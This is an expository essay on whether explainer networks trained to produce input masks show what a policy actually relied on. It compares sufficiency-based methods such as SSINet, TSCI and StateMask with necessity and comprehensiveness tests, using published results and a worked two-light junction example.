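# Whether a network trained to imitate a policy can show an overseer what the policy used

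## How a second network is trained to explain a policy

A policy is a function that maps an input to a choice. It might map a camera frame to a steering angle, a patient's record to a diagnosis, or a row of three numbers to "go". The term comes from reinforcement learning, but here it also covers image classifiers, around which most of the methods below were developed. When the policy is a large neural network, hardly anyone can tell why it made a particular choice by inspecting its weights. One family of methods therefore trains a second network, the explainer, which takes in the whole input and outputs a mask that marks which parts to keep and which to hide. Training favours masks that keep little of the input but still enough to reproduce the policy's choice. People then see, for example, a photograph with everything blacked out except a few regions. This implies that the policy relied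 on those regions, but researchers disagree about when that is true.

People usually want such a picture because a policy can be right for the wrong reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a set of photographs in which only the polar bears appear with snow. A classifier could score 100% on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Measuring accuracy on those photographs would not expose this, but a mask that kept the snow and hid the bear might. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, found a real case in which their mask for "train" included the tracks. Most training photographs of trains also show tracks, so they concluded that the classifier had learned to treat tracks as a sign of a train. An overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether a policy may run and when to stop it,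 would want to find such problems before the policy runs where those cues are missing.

Hiding part of an input takes more than deleting it. Most networks accept only inputs of a fixed size, so something has to stand where the hidden part was. That something is the fill value: zero (black, in an image), a blurred copy of the original, or a random draw. Write x for the input, m for the mask (1 for keep, 0 for hide) and r for the fill value. The masked input is then

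x̃ = m · x + (1 − m) · r,

one part of the input at a time. Many explainers output marks between 0 and 1, which dim a pixel without removing it. No fill is quite empty. A green patch, as Dabkowski and Gal point out, may pass for grass and push up the score for "giraffe".

The masked input goes to a predictor, which is whatever must reproduce the choice from it. Training runs in a loop. The explainer produces a mask for one input, the predictor makes a choice from the masked version, and a loss function scores how far that choice lies from a target. An optimiser then nudges the explainer's weights to lower the loss, and the next input follows. In its plainest form the loss is

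L = distance(target, predictor(x̃)) + λ · size(m),

where the number λ sets the price of keeping more. Without the second term the explainer could keep everything and score perfectly. Practical versions add further terms. Stalder and colleagues penalise ragged masks, and they also feed the classifier the opposite image, with the kept region blacked out and the rest showing, and favour masks that leave it as uncertain as possible there.

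### Three choices of predictor

In the simplest design, the predictor is the policy itself, frozen so that training changes only the explainer's weights. Dabkowski and Gal used this design with image classifiers, and Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) used it with driving and game-playing policies in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, with a network they call SSINet. If the target is the policy's own choice on the full input, training imitates only the policy. The mask can then show which part of the input still leads this policy to the same choice when the rest is filled in.

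The training target can also be the correct label from the data set. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, note that the mask then explains the explainer and the frozen model together, not the model alone. Stalder and colleagues trained on correct labels, partly to get masks for objects that the classifier had missed. In a few photographs, the strongest mask belonged to a class other than the classifier's first choice, and they suggest that the explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier did. If so, the explainer might be a good detector, but its masks are weaker evidence of what the classifier was doing.

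A photograph that is mostly black is unlike anything the policy met in training, so the policy's response to one may mean little. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to using the frozen policy as the predictor. Methods such as L2X and INVASE instead train a new predictor together with the explainer. The explainer learns which parts of the input to keep, and the predictor learns to make the most of whatever this particular explainer keeps. The predictor is trained to imitate either the policy's choices or the correct labels in the data, and in the second case the policy isn't used at all. Either way, the mask shows how small a part of the input is enough for a pair of networks trained for this purpose to recover the answer.

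The remaining design, which Jethani and colleagues proposed as REAL-X, also trains a new predictor but keeps the explainer's masks out of that predictor's training. Each part of the input is hidden with probability one half, regardless of what the input contains, and the predictor is trained to give the answer from whatever is left. A predictor that learned this perfectly would give, for any subset of the inputs, the probability of each answer given those values alone. The explainer then has to find small subsets on which this predictor does well, and it cannot influence what the predictor learns. When the target is the policy's choices, the predictor learns to guess them from partial information. The explainer's masks are therefore judged by how well the kept values predict the policy's choice, averaged over what the hidden values might have been. This measures the policy's behaviour across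 a whole body of data, and only indirectly how it handled one input.

So only the frozen design runs the policy on the masked input. With a new predictor, a perfect score shows that the kept inputs contain enough information for *some* network to match the policy. Showing what the policy itself used takes a further argument.

### One network for every input

One can also find a good mask without an explainer network, by starting from scratch on each input and repeatedly trying a mask, checking the policy's response and adjusting the mask. Dabkowski and Gal wrote in 2017 that this normally takes more than 100 rounds per image. Their trained network needed a single pass and could process over a hundred images a second. Doing most of the computation once, in training, so that each later explanation needs very little is called amortisation.

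Stalder and colleagues (2022) timed their explainer on 210 photographs and one classifier. The slowest search method they tried took almost six hours, or about 100 seconds a photograph, while the explainer took eight seconds for all 210. Training the explainer had taken up to twelve hours, about as long as the search method would need for 420 photographs. More recent papers also report large differences in speed. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report 0.004 seconds per explanation for their explainer, against 4.7 and 12.8 seconds for two methods that work on each image separately. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) report 0.016 seconds against 13.6. A vehicle makes several choices a second, so a method that takes thirteen seconds is too slow for an overseer who wants a mask for each choice while the vehicle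 is still moving.

A trained explainer is fast, but each new policy needs its own, as Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge. Training also needs a representative set of inputs, which the owner of a closed system may not hand over. A search method tests its mask on the policy as it goes, but a trained explainer in use only predicts which mask would do well, so it can be wrong about an input without the procedure detecting the error. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is why their explainer, the best on average over four image classifiers, came only fifth on one of them, and they show cases where it marks the wrong areas. As a compromise, Schinagl and colleagues let the explainer take a few extra training steps on the image being explained. Three steps improved every score they measured and raised the time to about half a second.

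### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the policy reached its choice, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two and illustrate the difference with a hypothetical language model. An explainer highlights random content words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, and they would do better at their task as a result. But the highlighting would not show which words the model had relied on. Testing whether explanations help people therefore does not test whether the explanations are faithful.

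People also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not have needed the explanation. A false explanation is most dangerous where it carries authority. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false explanation of it. An overseer of a policy is in much the same position, and may stop investigating when a mask fits neatly around the object everybody expected, though an absurd-looking mask would at least raise questions.

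Researchers often grade masks by how well they match boxes that people have drawn around the objects in a photograph, a measure that rewards neatness. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this measure to compare explainers trained against one fixed classifier with explainers trained against a changing pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. With the same training objective, the explainers trained against the pool had the lower localisation error, 33.4% against 35.7%. But they warn that this better-scoring method looks for regions that any hypothetical classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

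Better measures test the model directly, without involving people. A typical one restores or removes parts of the input in the order the explanation ranks them, and tracks how quickly the model's output recovers or collapses. Møller and colleagues train their explainer directly on such a measure and, like many others, call the resulting score "faithfulness". The score is evidence of how faithful an explanation is, given assumptions about the values that replace removed inputs and about how inputs combine, but a method can raise the score without making its explanations more faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, observes that researchers still assess it only through proxies, that these proxies rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

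### The two-light policy

With a trained network nobody has the true account to hold a mask against. With a rule short enough to write down, everybody does. Take a vehicle at a junction with a left light a, a right light b and a sign c. A light has the value 1 when it is green and 0 when it is red. The sign has the value 1 when it says "left" and 0 when it says "right". The policy is

choice = a if c = 1, and b if c = 0,

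where a choice of 1 means go and 0 means stop. It works in two steps: it reads the sign, and then it reads only the light that the sign names. The sign never says whether to go. It decides which other input matters, and that makes it a control-flow input, a kind that Jethani and colleagues single out because explainers can easily leave it unmarked. They expect such inputs to be common outside toy examples, for instance in medicine, where one blood test may determine which scan is worth reading.

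In the test state, both lights are green and the sign says left (a = 1, b = 1, c = 1). The vehicle goes. On this run the policy read c and then a, and never read b. A mask for this state marks each of the three inputs as kept or hidden. For example, keeping a and c and hiding b, with zero as the fill value, turns the input (1, 1, 1) into (1, 0, 1).

People test a mask against three definitions. The kept inputs are *sufficient* if they alone reproduce the choice. They are *comprehensive* if removing only them changes the choice or sharply lowers the policy's confidence in it. An input is *but-for necessary* if changing it alone would have changed the choice. Testing for sufficiency or comprehensiveness requires hiding some inputs, so the result depends on the fill value and the predictor. Testing for but-for necessity requires neither, because it compares two complete inputs.

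## The view that inputs sufficient to reproduce a choice explain it

Some researchers hold that an explanation needs only sufficiency, the property explainers are trained for. On this view, if a policy makes the same choice from a few kept inputs as from the whole input, those inputs explain the choice. Shi and colleagues put the view as two requirements on a mask. "Maximum behavior resemblance" means the policy acts on the masked frames almost as it acts on the full ones, through a whole episode. "Minimum region retaining" means the mask keeps as little as possible. They write that features meeting both requirements "constitute most evidence for the agent's decisions".

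There is a good case for this view because its test runs on the policy itself and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what a driver should look at. If blacking out the houses, trees and sky in a camera frame hardly changes the steering, the policy can evidently do without them, at least in that frame and with black as the fill value. The test requires no labels and no retraining or other changes to the policy. The standard also covers bad choices, which an overseer needs explained more than good ones. Shi and colleagues call a policy interpretable even when it acts badly, provided the explanation is faithful to the policy's reasons.

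### How SSINet produces a mask

The policies that SSINet explains have two parts. A feature extractor compresses each frame into a small grid of numbers, and a two-layer action predictor turns those numbers into an action. In the first stage of training, both parts learn together by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. Shi and colleagues then run the trained policy in its environment and record 50,000 frames, each paired with the action the policy took.

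In the second stage they freeze both parts and add a decoder, which is all that still learns. The frozen extractor now serves the explainer as well: it compresses the frame as before, and the decoder expands the result into a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The fill value is zero, so the masked frame is just the frame multiplied by the mask. With s for the frame and π for the policy, the loss for each frame has the plain form given earlier:

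L = ½ ‖π(m · s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖m‖₁.

The distance is half the squared difference between the two actions, the size is the sum of the mask's values, and the weight α on the size is 0.04 in their main setting.

Shi and colleagues share the extractor because it speeds up training, lowers the risk of overfitting and makes the mask "compatible" with the policy. The loss doesn't require the decoder to show which features the action predictor relies on. The extractor's output may contain much that the action predictor ignores, and the decoder may use any of it to find a low-penalty mask that preserves the action.

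Multiplication also fails when important features are black, as Shi and colleagues found with the Atari game Tennis. A black pixel has the value 0, and 0 times any mask value is 0, so the policy gets the same input whether the mask keeps or hides the pixel. The size penalty then drives the mask to 0 there whether or not the policy relies on the pixel. Shi and colleagues fixed this by adding a small value to every pixel, so that no important feature was black. This fix requires someone to notice the problem first, which is easy in Tennis because everybody knows that the ball and the players matter.

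### A causal definition that turns back into reproduction

A year later, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to find the causes of a policy's actions with a method they call TSCI. They start from Granger causality, an idea from the statistics of time series: a cause is something that helps to predict its effect. In their version, a set of features F causes the policy's actions if the policy chooses better actions with F than without it. "Better" means closer to the optimal action a*. Writing d for the distance between two actions, the contribution of F at one moment is

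d(a*, action without F) − d(a*, action with everything).

They sum this over an episode, weighting later moments less, and can include a similar term for the reward the policy expects. If the sum is positive, F contains a cause.

Nobody knows the optimal action in a game like Enduro, so nobody can compute this. The way round it is the triangle inequality, the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. It gives

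d(a*, action without F) − d(a*, action with everything) ≤ d(action without F, action with everything),

and a* has vanished from the right-hand side. If the right-hand side is zero, hiding F did not make the actions any worse, and F counts as non-causal. TSCI therefore trains its explainer to hide as much as it can while keeping the right-hand side close to zero. But the right-hand side is just the difference between the choice on the masked input and the choice on the full one. Apart from the summing over episodes, a different distance and the optional reward term, this is SSINet's loss again.

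The original aim was a set of features that all contribute. The replacement bound guarantees only that the hidden features contributed nothing, so the size penalty has to remove any idle features from those kept. However, the bound also, perhaps by accident, accounts for features that mislead the policy, which are the ones an overseer would most like to hear about. Under the original definition, a misleading feature is not a cause, because hiding it brings the action closer to the optimum and its contribution is therefore negative. The bound compares the policy only with itself, so hiding a misleading feature changes the action and counts against the mask. TSCI's training objective arguably describes the policy better than the definition it came from, but it is still a test of sufficiency, and calling the result causal adds no evidence.

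### What the experiments measured

Shi and colleagues show matched actions mainly through sequences of frames, in which the masked policy does almost what the original does. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often actions matched for VisionMask, a later explainer of the same kind. Given the masked frame, the frozen policy chose the original action in 90.8% of cases in Super Mario Bros, 90.6% in the racing game Enduro, 95.3% in Seaquest and 97.7% in Ms. Pac-Man. Those figures mostly reflect common actions. When every action counts equally, however rare, the match rates drop to 70%, 55%, 49% and 87%. An emergency stop is a rare action for a vehicle, and a 49% match rate on it would be poor.

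Zuo and colleagues also found that their policies were sensitive to zero and to blur as fill values, so they picked a constant for each game. A matched action therefore reflects the policy, the mask and the fill value together. It is still the most direct evidence available under this view, because it comes from running the policy being explained.

Shi and colleagues also let the policy drive from masked frames for whole episodes in Duckietown, a simulated town where it earns reward for keeping to the middle of the right-hand lane. The policy had learned on one map, and they tested it on ten, averaging its reward over 15 episodes on each. On nine of the ten, it earned more from the masked frames than from the full ones. In Atari games, the average return (the total reward of an episode) was likewise at least as high with TSCI's masks as without them. Shi and colleagues conclude that SSINet's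 masks keep what is relevant to the task and filter out the rest.

That may well be right, but it counts against the claim that the masks explain the original policy. A policy that made the same choices would earn the same return. Fifteen episodes leave some room for chance, but if the gain is real, the masked policy was choosing differently, and something in the blacked-out background had been making the original policy drive worse. A faithful explanation of the original policy's driving would have to include that background, and these masks remove it. An overseer looking at them would see that the policy uses the road lines but would miss the distraction that lowers its reward.

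On the tenth map, S-turn-city, Shi and colleagues describe a corner between grass and a lake where the mask drifts off the white edge line onto the lake and the grass, and the vehicle gets stuck. They interpret this as the policy's attention shifting to the background. But the corner was presumably as new to the decoder as it was to the policy, so the drift might equally be the decoder's mistake. When the policy is driving from masked frames, a mask that loses the edge line could even cause the vehicle to get stuck.

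*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explicitly aims to preserve reward, and it hides time steps instead of pixels. Its mask network takes each state as input and either lets the policy act or substitutes a random action. The network is trained to substitute random actions on as many steps as possible while keeping the total reward close to what the policy earns on its own. Over ten games, the reward differed from the original by 5.2% on average and 15% at most. In Pong, the steps that mattered most were those in which the ball was approaching the policy's own paddle. When Cheng and colleagues attacked the Pong policy on the 10% of steps that StateMask rated most important, its winning rate fell by about 85 percentage points.

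This is good evidence about which moments matter to the score. It doesn't show what in the frame led to the choice, because masking a step just discards the policy's choice. For the vehicle at the junction, StateMask might mark the moment of reaching the lights, but it could not show which light the vehicle obeyed.

Unlike SSINet's evaluation, StateMask's objective treats a gain in reward as an error, as well as a loss. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) later drop that safeguard and maximise the masked policy's reward, with a bonus for every random step. They prove that this is safe if a random action is, on average, never better than the policy's own in any state, since the masked policy then can't beat the original. No such limit applies to SSINet, which changes the policy's input and then lets the policy act.

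In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained new policies that could see only the pixels a given method had kept. They compared SSINet with two older methods, gradients and perturbation. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Perturbation blurs one patch at a time and records the effect on the output. They repeated the comparison for TSCI and added SARFA, a perturbation method that discounts effects on actions other than the chosen one. The average returns over five training runs were as follows.

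| Method that chose the visible pixels | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2,903 | 2,517 | – |
| SSINet | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 | – |
| Perturbation | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradient | 820 | 836 | 298 |

The trained explainers do best in every comparison. But these returns come from a newly trained policy, and the success of a newly trained predictor does not necessarily reflect what the old policy used. Retraining measures whether the kept pixels are relevant to the *task*.

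The last kind of evidence compares masks with road lines that people marked by hand. Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line as the "true" features, because the reward depends on lane position and because human drivers watch these lines. They scored each mask on the share of the lines it kept and the share of the background it hid. They then made a range of masks for one policy by varying α, and compared the two scores with the return from masked frames on four maps. Neither score predicted the return very well alone, but their product accounted for 50% to 76% of its variation, which suggests that masks that keep the lines and little else do help this policy drive.

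People marked the features they expected the policy to use, so a mask that agrees with their marks is plausible but not necessarily faithful. If the policy had been steering by the rooftops, a faithful mask would have shown rooftops and scored badly. Comparing policies is more informative. Shi and colleagues trained policies with three different learning algorithms. The masks for all three kept the road lines, but those for the best driver dropped most of the background, while those for the other two kept a good deal of it. So the masks respond to the policy and don't just detect road lines. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the policies' choices and how much from the explainer, because the explainer's frozen half comes from the policy and differs along with it.

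### The smallest mask at the junction

The two-light policy allows a stricter check. In its test state, (1, 1, 1), the vehicle goes after reading c and then a, and there are only eight possible masks. For each mask, the table shows the input with the hidden values set to zero and the resulting choice. The last column, used later, counts how many of *all* the ways to fill the hidden inputs lead to "go".

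| Kept | Masked input (a, b, c) | Choice with zero fill | Fillings that give "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 0) | stop | 4 of 8 |
| a | (1, 0, 0) | stop | 3 of 4 |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | go | 3 of 4 |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | stop | 2 of 4 |
| a, b | (1, 1, 0) | go | 2 of 2 |
| a, c | (1, 0, 1) | go | 2 of 2 |
| b, c | (0, 1, 1) | stop | 1 of 2 |
| a, b, c | (1, 1, 1) | go | 1 of 1 |

The smallest mask that preserves "go" keeps only b, the light that the policy never read. Replacing the sign with a zero sets it to "right" rather than removing it, so the policy now reads the right-hand light, which is green. The mask correctly describes how the policy handles the input (0, 1, 0), but the vehicle was never in that state.

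Changing α, the weight on mask size in SSINet's loss, doesn't help. Keeping b gives a loss of α, keeping a and c gives 2α, and keeping nothing gives ½ because the choice is wrong. The best mask is therefore b when α is below ½ and empty when α is above it. No positive α makes a and c, the pair the policy actually used, the best mask. Shi and colleagues also propose raising α step by step and treating whatever survives longest as the most important feature. On the road, this procedure picked out the nearer lines and their inner edges, which seems sensible, but at this junction it would pick out b, which the policy didn't use.

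The smallest masks explain little of the policy's other behaviour. In all four states where the vehicle stops, an empty mask reproduces the choice, since the policy also stops when every input is zero. An overseer who asked why the vehicle had stopped would get a blank picture. A red light has the same value as the fill, just like a black feature in Tennis. The policy reads the sign in all eight states, but the smallest mask shows it in only one, where the sign says left, the left light is green and the right light is red. Filling with ones instead of zeros would still leave the smallest mask empty in the test state, because the hidden inputs would keep the values they already had.

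### Fixing the choice whatever the other inputs are

A defender of sufficiency can fairly reply that this only shows zero to be a bad fill value, and that a proper test should not depend on one. Logicians and computer scientists have such a test. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a sufficient reason as a set of inputs that fixes the choice whatever values the other inputs take. For a policy f, an input x and a set S of kept inputs, the condition is

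f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible z.

In the test state, b now fails, because the vehicle would stop if the left light were red and the sign still at "left". Every other single input also fails, but two pairs pass. Keeping a and c guarantees "go", because the sign points to the left light, which is green. Keeping a and b also guarantees it, because the sign makes no difference when both lights are green.

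Both reasons are minimal in both senses that Bassan and colleagues distinguish. Neither contains a smaller sufficient reason, and no sufficient reason has fewer inputs, so the definition gives no grounds for preferring one to the other. Yet only the pair a and c matches what the policy read on this run. The pair a and b is logically correct, because two green lights do guarantee "go", but it includes a light that the policy ignored and leaves out the sign that determined which light it read. An overseer who wants to know whether the vehicle obeys signs would find a "yes" in the pair a and c and no answer in the pair a and b. An explainer trained to find a smallest reason could return either pair.

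The strict condition also tends to make reasons large. In a photograph, "whatever the other inputs are" covers every possible pattern of pixels, including static and pictures of other objects, so a reason may have to include most of the photograph to guarantee the choice. Researchers have therefore relaxed the condition, requiring only that the choice stay the same with probability at least δ when the hidden inputs take random values. The last column of the table shows the result for the junction if all fillings are equally likely. At δ = 75%, b alone is again a minimal reason, and a alone is equally good.

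In the same column, keeping b preserves "go" in three fillings out of four, but keeping both b and the sign preserves it in only one out of two. Showing more of the input can therefore make the explanation less sufficient. So when a search drops inputs one at a time and reaches a point where no single removal works, a smaller sufficient set may still exist. Bassan and colleagues point out that, as a consequence, it is NP-hard to find a set that meets the relaxed condition and contains no smaller one that does, even for decision trees, which people usually count as readable models. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow.

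### What it costs to check a reason, and networks that learn to give one

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) separates three easily confused tasks: finding the smallest sufficient reason, checking whether a given set is sufficient, and counting the fillings that preserve the choice. It treats the count as a generalisation of the check. For the two-light policy, a table of eight rows is enough for all three. For a neural network, even the check takes a lot of computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the check as a query to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no filling changes the choice, and notes that such queries are NP-complete. To reduce the computation, it merges neurons that behave alike, producing a smaller network whose outputs are ranges that enclose the original's outputs. If every output in the range leads to the same choice, the proof also holds for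 the original network.

In theory, settling for an approximately smallest set helps little. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that when the inputs outside the set are replaced with zero or another fixed value, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for n inputs and any ε above zero. When ε is small, that factor is close to n, so for an image of ten thousand pixels even a very weak guarantee is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and quick methods often find small sets, but an overseer can't assume that a set found by a quick method is the smallest or passes the strict test.

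A variant that takes less computation can show an overseer which inputs the policy needs in general, but not which ones explain a particular choice. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that a *global* reason, one that preserves choices on average over a fixed data set, can be minimal and still quick to find, even for neural networks. In its strict form, a global reason for the two-light policy has to include both lights and the sign, because each matters at some junction. It therefore doesn't show which of them mattered at this junction.

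Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the heavy computation in another way, by training the policy itself to output reasons. Their network has two outputs, a choice and a mask, which share the same hidden layers. It makes a choice from the full input, replaces the values its mask hides, and makes a second choice from the result. The loss penalises wrong choices on the full input, second choices that differ from the first, and masks that leave much of the input visible. The replacements can be fixed values, random values, or values within a set distance of the originals that an attack algorithm picks to change the choice.

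Under such an attack, the network's reasons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, included 1.4% of the pixels and held up in 99.3% of cases. On ImageNet photographs, they included 0.5% of the pixels and held up in 80.9% of cases. Reasons found by an older search method on an ordinary network held up in 90.9% of cases but included 79% of each photograph. Bassan and colleagues call the share that held up "faithfulness", but it measures sufficiency.

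Their attack could move each hidden pixel by at most 0.12, so it did not test whether the choice holds "whatever the other inputs are". If the junction's sensors reported brightness between 0 and 1 and the policy treated anything above 0.5 as green, shifts of 0.12 would never change a light or the sign, and the empty mask would pass. Also, an attack's failure to change the choice does not prove that no change to the hidden inputs would. The results also depend on how the hidden inputs are filled. On MNIST, sets found by Anchors, another search method, preserved the network's choice 97.5% of the time under attack and 91.1% with random values, but only 16.1% with zeros, though the sets and the network were the same in all three tests.

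A network that outputs its own reasons in a fraction of a second is attractive to an overseer who can specify how a policy will be built. Training a network to do this lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet and by less than two on the other data sets, and raised it slightly on MNIST. The method can't explain a policy that already exists, because training that policy this way produces a different one. It also doesn't show which of several sufficient sets the network relied on. When Bassan and colleagues reduced the penalty on mask size almost to zero on MNIST, the masks settled at about half of the pixels. They believe that this half was arbitrary, a result of the random initial weights, but probably still sufficient.

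## The view that an explanation must name inputs the choice depended on

If an arbitrary half of the pixels is enough to reproduce a choice, the other half may well be enough too, so testing whether the kept inputs are enough won't show which half the policy relied on. Other researchers therefore test the policy without the marked inputs. If it makes the same choice just as confidently, it evidently didn't need them, and the claim that it used them is weak.

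Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Beyond Sufficiency* with an example from heart recordings. During some heart attacks, part of the trace rises in certain leads and dips in the opposite ones. The two patterns occur together so often that a classifier might reach the diagnosis from either. If it has learned to rely mainly on the rise, hiding the rise changes the diagnosis and hiding the dip doesn't. Yet a mask that showed only the dip could still pass as a sufficient explanation.

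Ma and colleagues also measured the difference on one recording from a data set called Epilepsy. Three explainers each marked half of the recording, and each marked half preserved the classifier's choice. Removing the half marked by TimeX lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001. The drop was 0.514 for TimeX++, a later version, and 0.740 for TimePNS, their own method. The ranking is weak evidence because they picked this recording to illustrate their point and trained TimePNS with necessity in mind. The 0.001 drop is still striking, but it has two possible explanations. The classifier may have ignored the half that TimeX marked, or it may have used that half while the other half contained the same evidence. Removing inputs doesn't show which explanation is right, and most of the problems with this view come from that limitation.

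TimePNS begins with a mask trained for sufficiency in the usual way. Another network learns to describe each recording by underlying factors and how they influence one another over time. The method sets one factor at one moment to a reference value, works out the effect on the others, turns the result back into a recording and runs the frozen classifier on it. The drop in the classifier's confidence is that factor's necessity score, and further training shifts the mask towards factors with high scores. Ma and colleagues change factors rather than editing the recording directly because signals in a real recording change together, and overwriting one stretch can produce a recording that could never occur. The quality of the scores therefore depends on how accurately the network has learned the factors and their influence on one another.

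### Two scores for a marked passage

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections, proposed the two scores that have since become standard. People had marked the passages that support the right answer in each text, which researchers call rationales, and a model's own rationale is whatever passage its explanation picks out. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its chosen answer on the whole text x, m(x∖r) for the probability it gives the same answer once the rationale r is gone, and m(r) for the probability it gives from the rationale alone. Then

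comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it greatly lowers the probability of the model's prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale lowers that probability little. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a film review, 0.30 without the marked words and 0.85 from the marked words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, so the rationale does well on both. If the model had still given 0.88 without the marked words, comprehensiveness would have been 0.02, with sufficiency unchanged. Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the marked words raises the probability.

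Many explanation methods rank words instead of selecting a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while a random ranking scored 0.058 and 0.330. On a fact-checking task, ranking words by the model's attention weights scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness and a random ranking scored 0.034. Both scored 0.122 for sufficiency. Without the random baseline, a reader might take 0.037 as weak evidence that the model relied on those words.

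When they introduced their two scores, DeYoung and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that these are necessarily the best metrics", and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question. They preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they didn't want to privilege any one metric. They also left out models in which the predictor sees only the selected passage, because they assumed such models are faithful by construction. Researchers still use both scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports them for language models in 2026, but uses the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself, so that a fall from 0.02 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.09.

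### How the words people choose score

One might expect a careful person's rationale to do well on both scores. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this on six data sets with four kinds of model, and often it did not. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four, average comprehensiveness was between about 0.3 and 0.5. On five of the six data sets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models. (Carton and colleagues subtract the sufficiency difference from 1, so that high is good on both scores, and treat negative differences as zero.)

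Their examples show several reasons for a low score. In one, the annotator left out the title of the album the question was about, so the rationale was incomplete. In another, a model had to judge whether a man who "sits on a couch" is "laying down". The marked words were enough for a person but got a sufficiency of 0.002, apparently because the model hadn't learned what the words imply. Neither case counts against the scores, because a person's rationale is plausible by design but faithful only if the model happens to use the same words.

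In a third example, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only one. That insult alone was fully sufficient for the model to detect a personal attack, with a score of 1.0. Its comprehensiveness was only 0.001, because removing it left the other insult in place and barely changed the model's prediction. The low score correctly shows that the rationale is incomplete, but not that the model ignored the marked insult.

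Carton and colleagues also found scores that mostly reflected a model's default answer. The model for personal attacks answered "no attack" even when given an empty text. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one.", the annotator had marked nothing, and this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency. To correct for the default, they compute a "null difference", which is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence in the same answer on an empty one. Using their version of sufficiency, the corrected scores are

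normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of r − sufficiency of nothing) / null difference,

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness of r / null difference.

The correction lowers the empty rationale's score from 0.971 to 0, as it should. In the fact-checking data, it also removed a gap in comprehensiveness between "supports" and "refutes", which suggests that the gap came from the model's bias. Similar gaps remained in two other data sets. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy levelled off, so the same rationale can get quite different scores from two equally accurate models.

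### Removing inputs at the junction

In the test state of the two-light policy, both lights are green and the sign says left. The table shows what happens when zeros replace the inputs that a mask marks. The last column repeats the earlier results of keeping only those inputs.

| Marked inputs | State without them (a, b, c) | Choice | Comprehensive? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1, 1) | go | no | no |
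| a | (0, 1, 1) | stop | yes | no |
| b | (1, 0, 1) | go | no | yes |
| c | (1, 1, 0) | go | no | no |
| a, b | (0, 0, 1) | stop | yes | yes |
| a, c | (0, 1, 0) | go | no | yes |
| b, c | (1, 0, 0) | stop | yes | no |
| a, b, c | (0, 0, 0) | stop | yes | yes |

Comprehensiveness corrects the worst error of the sufficiency test. The smallest sufficient mask kept only b, the light that the policy never read. Removing b changes nothing, so an explanation that names only b fails the comprehensiveness test.

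The pair a and c also fails, although it is exactly what the policy read. Removing both turns the left light red but also sets the sign to "right", so the policy reads the right-hand light, which is green, and goes. The policy depended on a and c to reach its choice, even though it makes the same choice without them.

The smallest mask that passes both tests keeps a and b. It includes a light that the policy ignored and leaves out the sign. An explainer trained for both properties at once, with a low enough penalty on size, would therefore produce this wrong mask, and its perfect scores would give an overseer no reason to doubt it. Carton and colleagues' correction, which divides by the null difference, doesn't change the scores, because the policy stops on an empty input and the null difference is therefore 1.

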